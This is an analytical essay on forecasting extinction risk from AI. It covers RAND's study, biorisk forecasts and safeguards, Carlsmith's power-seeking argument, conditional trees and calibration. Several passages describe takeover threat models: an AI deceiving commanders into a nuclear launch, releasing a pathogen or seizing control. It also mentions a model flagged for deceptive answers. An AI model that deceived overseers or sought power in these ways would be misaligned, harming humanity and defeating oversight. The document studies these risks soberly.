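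The reader is right about RAND's hypothesis, because it concerned scenarios that somebody can describe. But an estimate of the probability of extinction also has to include methods nobody has thought of, as Ord's table does with its row for unforeseen risks. Finding a workable route would show that extinction is possible, but finding none in three scenarios is much weaker evidence that it is impossible.

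RAND's report partly addresses the objection that AI could combine several methods. It says that a capable attacker might well do so, and that no single weapon would then have to kill nearly everyone. It adds that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so humanity could die out even if enough people initially survived to rebuild. Such extinctions may be one reason why the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts for individual causes added up to less than their forecast for total extinction risk.

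How much a second hazard adds to the death toll depends on whether the same people would survive both. Suppose two hazards would each kill 99.9% of the world's eight billion people. About 8,000 people would survive both if surviving one had no bearing on surviving the other, but eight million would if the same remote communities survived each time. For two disasters that happen to coincide, the number is probably closer to eight million, because isolated islands are protected from many dangers. An attacker could reduce that number by using the second hazard against survivors of the first, so intent matters even more for combined attacks than for single ones.

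The Observatory's main objection is that AI could take control without killing many people, and then cause extinction by any means and at any pace. It points out that the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or 0.01% of the Dutch population, and that the country then surrendered. A commenter on the post complained that this changes the question, since RAND had studied ways of killing everyone.

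The objection does show that RAND's analysis covers only part of the risk. An AI that already governed the world would not need to hide, and it could spend decades building machines to replace its human maintainers. It would still need a reason to kill everyone, and the Observatory doesn't give one. The Dutch example is also a poor guide to how easily AI could take control. Dutch commanders were already facing an invading army and surrendered to save other cities. People who expected surrender to end in extinction would have much less reason to give up.

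### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

The RAND team ruled out extinction from pathogens less firmly than extinction from nuclear weapons, and forecasters have estimated the probability of the early stages of the pathogen route. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters in 2025. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants also made forecasts for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a particular level of ability by early 2026. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments.

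The generalists gave similar answers, whereas in the 2022 tournament the biological experts' median probability of extinction from pathogens was about 85 times the superforecasters'. Perhaps the two groups agree on how often epidemics will start but disagree about how bad one could become.

The risk is 1.5% in a world with that ability and 0.3% without it, a ratio of 5. The difference of 1.2 percentage points is 80% of the higher risk. If the ability causes the entire difference, four out of five of the epidemics in that world would not have happened without it.

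That calculation probably understates the forecasters' view of AI's effect, because the 0.3% is not a forecast for a world without the ability. It is an average over futures with and without it. If *p* is the probability that AI reaches the ability in time, and *r* is the risk if it doesn't, then

0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

If *p* is 10%, then *r* is 0.17%, the risk ratio is 9, and AI's part is 89%. A consistent forecaster with these figures could not have put *p* above 20%, because *r* would then be negative. This limit fits participants' beliefs, since most expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. But the figures are medians and may not describe any one participant.

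Because the forecast is conditional, some of the extra risk may also come from other abilities that AI would have gained by the time it matched top virologists. The 80% is therefore better read as the effect of rapid AI progress than of one skill.

AI has since met the condition. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team in April 2025. The institute thinks AI has probably also met another condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Participants who stood by their conditional forecasts should therefore have raised their overall estimates from 0.3% to around 1.5%.

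### What a laboratory trial changed

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not make this revision. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, although o3 had already passed the test and the definition now included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The respondents were not all the same kinds of people as in the earlier survey, which may explain part of the discrepancy. They may also have doubted that a written test is a good measure of real danger, a question examined in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026). Or people may overstate how much they would change their minds when they answer a hypothetical question.

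In the survey, forecasters predicted the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

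Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of the forecasts had at first ranged from 0.005% to 1%, and the answers then moved closer together. But the forecasters had also seen each other's forecasts, so the results don't explain all of the convergence.

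Because Active Site assigned access to the models at random, the trial measured a causal effect, which no conditional forecast can do. But in groups this size, 6.6% and 5.2% are about five people and four people, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to nearly a tripling. The trial also tested novices, so it doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists. Companies have released much more capable models since. The forecasters expected an AI group's success rate to be 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

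They also forecast the risk if a future trial found a larger effect. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did, their median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7%. Parry and colleagues point out that a fivefold increase in skill would thus roughly double the risk. Novices need more than laboratory skill to cause an epidemic, and many of the people who could cause one are not novices.

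### What safeguards might do

The 2025 study also has forecasts with safeguards, but for a different condition, in which AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk under that condition at 1.25%, or 0.4% with safeguards. The safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* include keeping the most advanced models proprietary, protecting them against users who try to get round their restrictions, and requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

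| Assumption | Annual risk | Ratio to 0.3% | Excess over 0.3% | Excess as a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches the top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 5 | 1.2 points | 80% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% | 4.2 | 0.95 points | 76% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 1.3 | 0.1 points | 25% |
| A future trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% | 2.3 | 0.4 points | 57% |

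On these forecasts, the safeguards remove about nine tenths of the extra risk. Subtracting the 0.4% from the 1.5% would be a mistake because the two forecasts depend on different AI abilities. AI had met the condition for the 1.5% by April 2025, but the trial gave no sign that models of that time could help novices on anything near the scale the safeguards forecast assumes.

The safeguards are incomplete. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes mandatory screening in the United States as proposed legislation in spring 2026. Restrictions on proprietary models also don't cover capable models whose weights anyone can download, a gap that *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (Tabarrok, 2026) mentions.

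In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of people using its models for work that could support biological weapons. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) says these users had hidden which countries they were in. Tabarrok observes that nobody outside the company knows whether they meant to build weapons, and that some safeguards seem to have worked, but that the base rate is unknown. We also can't tell from five detected cases what fraction of attempts the company catches. The cases are good evidence that people try to use AI this way, but very weak evidence of how much it raises the risk.

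### From an epidemic to extinction

An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is a very long way from extinction. The annual chance of extinction from the epidemics that AI adds is

P(added epidemic) × P(a tenth of humanity dies | epidemic) × P(extinction | a tenth of humanity dies).

The institute's forecasts cover only the first term. *Extinction of the human species* points out that the last term would require any survivors to be unable to support themselves or reproduce.

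Forecasts from the 2022 tournament give a rough estimate of the extra extinction risk. If the chance that people cause an epidemic of this size is 0.3% each year, the chance of at least one between 2022 and 2100 is about 21%. The superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity in that time, which implies that about 4% of these epidemics would become global catastrophes. They gave a 0.01% chance of extinction from such a pathogen, which implies that about 1% of those catastrophes would cause extinction. Multiplying the extra 1.2% annual risk of an epidemic by these two fractions gives an extra extinction risk of about 6 in a million per year. If this continued from 2028 until 2100, it would total roughly 0.04%, about a tenth of the superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI.

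The calculation assumes that AI makes epidemics more frequent but no worse. It adds four times the original risk to the superforecasters' 0.01%. The same calculation for the biological experts' 1.01% would add about 4 percentage points, if nearly all of that risk came from engineered pathogens. The choice of forecasters changes the answer by a factor of 100, far more than any plausible correction to the risk ratio would.

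AI could also change the later terms. It might help someone make a deadlier pathogen, or help doctors contain an outbreak sooner. The added epidemics may also be of a kind unlikely to cause extinction. Parry and colleagues count accidental releases as human-caused, but the RAND team thought extinction implausible unless someone intended it and took further action against isolated survivors. If most of the added epidemics were accidents, the risk of extinction would rise by much less than the number of epidemics. A useful survey would ask for separate estimates of the second and third terms for accidents, deliberate human attacks and attacks by an AI system, with and without advanced AI.

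### Where each disaster is counted

The table shows how four counting rules from the forecasting questions would treat some of these cases. The "cause of death" rule resembles the tournament's wording for pathogens, and "principal cause" is the Metaculus rule. The last column gives the but-for test.

| Event | Cause of death | Principal cause | Is AI a proximate cause? | Does it depend on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
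| An AI system releases a pathogen by itself | Pathogen | Probably AI | Yes | Yes |
| A terrorist makes a pathogen that would have been too difficult without AI | Pathogen | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| A terrorist uses AI but would have managed without it | Pathogen | Pathogen | Unclear | No |
| AI draws an inexperienced laboratory into risky work, and a pathogen escapes | Pathogen | Pathogen | Probably not | Yes |
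| An AI system deceives commanders into launching nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| People fight a nuclear war over an AI race | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons | Probably not | Yes |
| An AI system secretly organises the production of potent greenhouse gases | Climate change | Probably AI | Yes | Yes |

Under the cause-of-death rule, all of the experts' 1.5% counts as pandemic risk and none as AI risk. Under the but-for test, 1.2 points, or 80%, count as AI risk and 0.3 as pandemic risk. If AI counts whenever somebody used it, its share could be nearly 100%, since most biologists will probably be using it by 2028. The but-for figure applies only to the forecast as a whole. After an actual epidemic, investigators might never learn whether it was one of the four in five that would not have happened without AI.

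For nuclear war, the choice of rule affects the probability of extinction less than the probability of a global catastrophe. Suppose the 2022 superforecasters left AI-triggered nuclear wars out of their AI figures, and that such wars made up half of their nuclear risk. Counting them as AI risk would nearly double the probability that AI causes a global catastrophe, from 2.13% to 4.13%, but would raise the probability that it causes extinction only from 0.38% to about 0.42%. For pathogens, the effect on extinction risk would be even smaller using the superforecasters' numbers, but very large using the biological experts'.

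More recent forecasts use the proximate-cause rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard of forecasts by four AI models. In September 2026, their medians were a 12.3% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 with AI as the proximate cause and a 19% chance of one from any cause, so AI's share was about 65%. The institute also reports the LEAP experts' overall forecasts for similar questions, which didn't assume slow or rapid progress. They were 5% for AI and 10% for any cause, a share of 50%. Some of the gap between the two shares could come from how each expert or model classified an AI-assisted pandemic.

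### AI as a defence

The same advances in AI can make biology both safer and more dangerous. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will increase the amount and speed of biological work, most of it useful for medicine and public health. More work also creates more opportunities for accidents, particularly in poorly equipped laboratories and among hobbyists. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), writes that AI is changing everyday public health work and outbreak monitoring systems. Harvard's Belfer Center proposes using AI to screen orders for genetic material and detect epidemics early.

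These expectations and proposals don't measure how many outbreaks AI has stopped. The evidence for AI's protective effect is thinner than the evidence for its harmful effect, and even that consists mostly of forecasts and one small trial.

Other defences work whatever the cause of the disaster. Tabarrok argues that AI risk increases the value of preparing for pandemics, and we can estimate the increase from the institute's forecasts. Suppose better preparation stopped half of all human-caused epidemics before they killed 100,000 people. It would lower the annual risk by 0.15 percentage points if the risk were 0.3%, and by 0.75 points if it were 1.5%. Vermeer likewise recommends better pandemic surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons and restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues that there is still time to build several layers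 of defence, even though scientists have already used AI to produce new viruses.

AI's net effect on epidemic risk also depends on natural epidemics, which the institute's forecasts leave out. Suppose natural epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths have a 4% chance each year, and AI lowers that chance by a third through faster detection and vaccines. AI would then remove 1.3 percentage points of annual risk, slightly more than the 1.2 points it adds through human-caused epidemics, so large epidemics would be slightly less common overall.

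Extinction could still become more likely. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.0018% from natural pathogens and 0.01% from engineered ones. Reducing the natural risk by a third would lower the chance of extinction by 0.0006 percentage points, while a fivefold increase in the engineered risk would raise it by 0.04 points, more than 60 times as much.

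## Chains of conditional probabilities: Carlsmith's estimate and conditional trees

Estimating the chance that an AI-assisted epidemic would lead to extinction required three probabilities, each assuming that the previous step had happened. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) multiplied six such probabilities to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power over people will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on existential risk.

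Carlsmith considers what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. They outperform the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to predict what they would gain from power over people.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
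|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
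| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he added a note putting his estimate above 10%, but left the six numbers unchanged. A reader who is certain that APS systems will arrive and that people will want to build them would set the first two premises to 100%. Keeping the other four numbers then gives 9.9%, close to his later estimate.

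The total is very sensitive to the inputs. It ranged from about 1% to 40% when Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, and he writes that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The total also estimates the probability of disempowerment, not extinction. AI systems could disempower humanity by killing people, but Carlsmith thinks they could also gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful services. Extinction by this route must therefore be less likely than disempowerment.

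### Why the steps can't be estimated separately

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it is easy, there is a 10% chance that AI does a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and a 10% chance that such damage would grow into a complete takeover. If it is hard, both chances are 70%. The probability of each step averages 40% across the two cases, and multiplying the two averages gives a 16% chance of a takeover.

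The correct answer is 25%, the average of 1% (10% × 10%) and 49% (70% × 70%). Once AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, the forecaster should be 87.5% sure that it is hard to control, which raises the probability of the second step from 40% to 62.5%. The error grows quickly with the number of steps. With six steps like these, multiplying the averages gives 0.4%, but the correct figure is 5.9%.

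In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that people fail to condition each step's probability on the success of earlier steps, even when they know they should, because it is hard to imagine how much an unlikely success would change their minds. He adds that long chains also produce low numbers because the outcome may be reachable by routes that skip some steps, and because people tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone can shrink the product by adding steps.

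His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets implied a 74% chance.

This example is weaker than it looks. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, concedes that a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015. If Silver had used the markets' 74% for the last two stages combined and kept 50% for each of the first four, his forecast would still have been only 4.6%. It is also a single case, and it is memorable because the outcome was unlikely. The programmer Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) Yudkowsky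 also criticised, replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy.

### Soares's objection and Carlsmith's reply

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares raised the same objection to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He used a shorter version of the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. Their product is 77%, which he suspects is too low, partly because he hadn't properly allowed for the fallacy. Carlsmith's probabilities for the same premises are 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%.

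A chain can produce a high number if the forecaster is pessimistic enough. Soares's total is 17 times Carlsmith's, but his probability that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 is only 1.3 times as high. The rest of the gap comes from his views on how hard such systems are to control and how likely failures are to be fatal. At the low end, Rohin Shah reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he put his own numbers into the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, though he later thought 4% was closer.

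In his report, Carlsmith had already discussed the possible biases. He answers that a forecaster who guesses the total directly, or uses very few premises, can overlook how many things have to go wrong. He adds that a flaw in one method doesn't show that another is better. He rewrote the argument with three premises, and again with premises about things going well, and got about 5% each time. He admits this is a weak check because he was already used to his original numbers. He agrees with the critics about alternative routes and calls the product a lower bound, since somebody might, for instance, build APS systems out of scientific curiosity even if the second premise were false.

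The estimate also depends on which outcome the forecaster breaks into steps. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that Carlsmith asks how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe, when he could have asked how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. If safety required six successes, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, humanity would have a 26% chance of reaching it. Giving each step a middling probability would then make the danger look larger. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a similar error in lists of separate routes to an outcome. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 1% chance, the total is 9.6%, but a forecaster who gives each route 5% will get 40%.

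### What superforecasters answered

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate the probability of each of the six premises. They answered individually, then discussed the questions as a team, and made their final updates in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports medians of 80%, 90% and 58% for the first three premises, all higher than Carlsmith's own estimates, and 25%, 5% and 40% for the last three, all much lower.

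The superforecasters thus gave a 42% chance that people would build APS systems under dangerous conditions, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But they gave only a 0.5% chance that those conditions would lead to an existential catastrophe, while he gave 25%. They disagreed with him most about whether a trillion dollars of damage would grow into the disempowerment of humanity. They also disagreed with him about whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely an ethical question.

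Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives 0.2%, but their median for all six premises together was 1%. We would expect this gap if they updated too little at each step. Taking medians can also create such a gap without any bias, as it probably did in the 2022 tournament. To help distinguish the two explanations, Good Judgment asked the forecasters whether the product of their own answers differed from their direct estimate, and in which direction.

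In a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI exists by 2070. Hadshar reports a 3% chance of extinction from the 2022 tournament on the same assumption. Carlsmith says the results changed his view somewhat, but not much. He found the written arguments unpersuasive and wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on such distant questions. But he accepts that low numbers from them must make him less confident in his view if high numbers would have made him more confident.

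### War, pandemics and the rest of AI's contribution

Carlsmith attaches no condition to his first premise, so the 65% should already allow for a war or pandemic that stops AI research before 2070, though it may not. Early in the report, he writes that people will probably be able to build very capable agents at some point "absent catastrophe", but his discussion of the 65% mentions no such disaster. The sources he lists there are a model based on trends in machine learning, forecasts from Metaculus and a 2017 expert survey. If he left out a 5% chance that a catastrophe halts AI, including it would make little difference, lowering the first premise to about 62% and the total to 4.9%.

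War could have a larger effect on the fourth and fifth premises, because governments at war may deploy systems they don't trust and are less likely to cooperate when something goes wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power conflict, and the two premises have probabilities of 85% and 60% if it happens and 60% and 35% if it doesn't. Their combined probability is then 51% with a conflict and 21% without, or 27% on average, close to Carlsmith's 26%. Preventing the conflict would lower the risk of existential catastrophe from 5.3% to 4.1%. More than a fifth of the risk would therefore depend on war, which isn't part of any of the premises.

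The estimate also covers only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. It would include a pathogen released by a power-seeking AI, since Carlsmith lists biological and nuclear weapons among the means such a system might use, but not a pathogen that a terrorist makes with AI's help. He explicitly leaves out cases where AI gives the wrong people power, and failures that don't involve power-seeking. If the excluded cases carried a 3% risk, AI's total would be between 5% and 8%, depending on how much they overlapped with his scenarios. Carlsmith also doesn't estimate existential risk from all causes, so AI's share of that risk can't be calculated from his figures.

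Growiec and Prettner split the problem differently, in an economic model of what a society should pay to avoid extinction. They distinguish p(doom), in their usage the probability of human extinction this century, from the probability of extinction once transformative AI has arrived. The two are related by

P(extinction) = P(AI arrives) × P(extinction | AI arrives) + P(no AI) × P(extinction | no AI).

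Their scenarios then branch according to whether AI takes over decision-making, whether its goals suit humans, and whether extinction follows immediately or later. Later extinction could come from the AI, after it gains a new ability, or from a random event. Growiec and Prettner call the probabilities of these scenarios highly uncertain, and the surveys of AI researchers described earlier didn't collect estimates for each branch. Calculating AI's net contribution requires the last term in the formula.

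### Conditional trees

Carlsmith chose his own steps, but McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for the events that would most change other people's estimates of the risk. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a new probability of extinction on each branch.

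The outcome is broader than Carlsmith's. The team took its definition from the 2022 tournament. The tournament's detailed rules included the same but-for test as the Metaculus extinction question, so many AI-assisted pandemics would count.

The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters gave quick answers to all of them, at about a minute each, and the team chose a smaller set for a longer survey. Eleven experts also answered some of these. To rank the questions, the team calculated each one's "value of information", meaning how far the answer would be expected to move a person's estimate of extinction. If the estimate moves from *p* to *q*, the size of the change is

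D = *q* ln(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)).

The value of information is the average of D over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each is.

One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. He or she gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030, and would raise the risk to 10% if that happened. The risk must then be 0.05% if it doesn't happen, because the two answers have to average out to 0.1%. D is 0.367 for a yes and 0.00015 for a no, so the value of information is

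0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 = 0.00198.

Learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction would be worth 0.00791 on the same scale, so this question is worth 25% of the maximum. The score depends on how much an event would change people's estimates as well as how likely it is, so an unlikely event can score well if it would change them a lot, and even a likely one scores zero if it would not change them at all.

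The table shows some of the results. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction from AI was 0.25%, and the experts' was 17%. Each cell lists, in order, the average probability of the event, how many times higher the extinction risk would be if it happened, and the percentage of the maximum value.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel or similar, by 2030 | 16%, ×13, 3.6% | 37%, ×1.9, 1.3% |
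| Specialists judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap, by 2030 | 39%, ×1.9, 1.4% | 25%, ×0.8, 0.2% |
| A leading company's AI behaves deceptively, by 2030 | 32%, ×3.2, 1.0% | 66%, ×1.1, 0.9% |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6%, ×23, 6.3% | Not asked |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power, by 2050 | 38%, ×2.4, 1.6% | 54%, ×1.4, 3.0% |
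| AI investment is high and safety efforts are inadequate, by 2070 | 38%, ×1.3, 0.5% | 19%, ×4.2, 10.2% |
| No AGI exists that passes tests of alignment, by 2070 | 34%, ×0.8, 0.4% | 46%, ×1.5, 14.7% |

Superforecasters would learn most from visible harm, and experts from whether anyone has managed to align AGI. In the last row, experts treat the absence of aligned AGI as bad news, but superforecasters may have taken it as a sign that there would be no AGI at all.

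These rankings are fragile. The superforecaster in the worked example accounts for nearly nine tenths of the 3.6% in the first row, and the other seven average about 0.5%. Only four to six experts answered each question, and none of the differences between questions is statistically significant. Still, the method's questions about 2030 were on average nine times as informative to superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

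The pathogen question is one of the few in which forecasters have linked human extinction from AI to another hazard. If extinction-level pathogens became feasible, the superforecasters would nearly double their estimate of the risk from AI, while the five experts who answered would on average lower theirs. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links in a tree to be causal, so the superforecasters may think such pathogens would give AI a weapon, or may only see them as a sign of rapid technological progress.

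Seven of the superforecasters also considered every combination of the first, second, fourth and fifth events in the table. By then their average estimate of extinction had risen to 0.94%, because two of them had roughly quadrupled theirs. They would raise the risk about elevenfold if all four events happened and cut it to a third if none did. They would raise it by a factor of 6.6 if the pathogens and the million deaths both occurred. Multiplying the separate effects from the earlier survey (1.9 and 23) gives a factor of 44, so effects, like probabilities, can't be multiplied as if they were independent.

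One of the events has probably already happened. The question about deception resolves as yes if a leading AI company publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, and OpenAI reported in 2024 that it had flagged a small fraction of answers from its o1-preview model as deceptive. Taken at face value, the earlier answers imply that superforecasters should have tripled their estimates and experts should have raised theirs by about a tenth, but it is possible that neither group did. After AI matched the best virologists, the biosecurity forecasters seem not to have revised their estimates as they had predicted, and many participants probably expected something more serious than a brief line in a safety report when they read the word "deceptive". McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the same participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved, to see whether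 they change their minds as much as they expected.

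## Whether anyone can be calibrated on extinction

Some participants in forecasting studies seem not to have revised their estimates when the events they had named occurred. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction against the outcome either, and this became a public argument in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and warned on X that AI developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity this decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a reply from Hubinger, who agreed with him and put the risk at more than 10% within ten years. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence's goals with human ones.

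Other researchers backed the warning. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior AI developers tend to be more worried. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Hinton told the BBC that 10% did not seem an unreasonable estimate of the risk of extinction.

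The supporters described different events. Coxon gave a date but no probability. Marks included outcomes "similarly bad" to extinction, and Christiano wrote that most people could die after a loss of control, a much weaker claim than that everyone would. Only Hinton endorsed anything like Hubinger's number, and Scribner reports that a month earlier he had told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". The two remarks are compatible, because a gut feeling can be reasonable even if outsiders have no way to check it.

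Most of the critics attacked the forecast itself. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, called the reaction a "doom loop" and said that markets, cooperation within the industry and work with government could limit the harm. The AI researcher Gary Marcus worried about cyberattacks and disinformation but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport doubted that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own, though he expected them to do a lot of damage. A reader could find all three persuasive and still put the probability of extinction at a few percent, in case they are wrong.

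Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects to p(doom) itself, calling it "a hunch with a percent sign". She also misattributes Coxon's 2030 deadline to Hubinger. The error matters because a 10% risk by the end of 2030 implies more than twice the yearly risk of 10% over a decade.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI lab, while the public hears a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had given the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. But Boeing would have records of flights and failures to support such a figure. There is an older dispute about whether a probability without such records should influence governments.

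### Reference classes, theories and track records

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on these forecasts, though they don't object to such forecasting as an academic exercise. They think that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgment.

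Estimating a probability from past cases requires a reference class, a set of earlier events similar enough to the one in question. An insurer can use accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by perhaps 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Greece's exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but a forecaster could have compared it with failed negotiations or withdrawals from other agreements. For extinction from AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these helps much in estimating whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

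A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has seen an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but researchers have observed thousands of small ones, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. They then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI risk researchers have no comparable theory or data. Some have tried to predict how much computing power AGI needs by comparing it with the human brain, but even a correct prediction would not help them estimate whether humans could control it.

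A list of hazards therefore mixes well-founded figures with guesses, and the guesses largely determine AI's share of the total. Ord said his 10% for AI could be three times too high or too low. Even if his other estimates were exactly right and the hazards never coincided, AI's share of existential risk could be anywhere from 27% to 77%.

Without cases or a theory, people have to rely on the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections wouldn't make anyone credible on an alien landing, and that AI extinction is similarly far from the questions on which forecasters have proved themselves. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The 2022 tournament offers some support for this.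 About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern, according to a Forecasting Research Institute finding quoted in a comment on its announcement.

Another of their arguments for inflation is weaker. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. But someone who finds 0.01% and 10% equally plausible should report about 5%, the average of the two, because that is the probability her beliefs imply. And if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast, so the incentive is to answer too low.

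### How many outcomes calibration needs

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. One outcome can't show this, and checking small probabilities takes many outcomes. If she gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, about three should happen. If none does, she has probably been overestimating, since there would be only a 5% chance of that if her figures were right.

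Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that overestimates of rare events are practically undetectable. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second knows it too but never answers below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the two forecasters answer separate sets of questions. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make around a hundred million forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, each would have to make around a trillion. The second forecaster is wrong on only about one question in a hundred, and by very little, so luck on the other questions affects the scores far more than these errors do.

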